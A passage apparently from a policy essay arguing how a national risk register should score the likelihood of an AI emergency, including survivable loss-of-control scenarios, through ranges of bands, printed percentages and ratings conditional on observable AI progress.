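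Leaving the score out, as RAND did, avoids inventing a consensus. It would be right for extinction, where the register's impact scale adds no information and the response would be the same whatever the likelihood. For a smaller AI emergency, though, omitting the score has a drawback that it does not have for a rarely discussed hazard. Readers who find dozens of scored risks and an unscored AI entry may conclude that officials think AI matters less. The median expert in the 2026 survey attributes about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

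For a survivable loss-of-control scenario, it would be better to publish a range of bands without a central point. The range might well be 1 to 4. This would look very wide, but the uncertainty line for digital resilience failure already covers three of the five bands, and covering a fourth would accurately reflect how much experts disagree. Planners would at least learn that the emergency could be as likely as a pandemic, which they couldn't learn from a score of 1 or 2.

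Officials should print the percentages as well, because a line on the matrix stops at the edge of the lowest band. Estimates of 0.19% and 0.008% would both appear at the left-hand end, even though the people who made them had very different reasons.

The range would be more useful if parts of it were tied to conditions that people can observe. "Likelihood 1 if AI remains an assistant, 3 if it matches the best human experts by 2030" would fairly summarize the 2026 forecasts for a global catastrophe, and experts could give a similar pair for a British emergency. Planners would then know which developments should change the rating, and the department that owned the risk could revise the rating when those developments occurred, without first getting optimists and pessimists to agree on a number.
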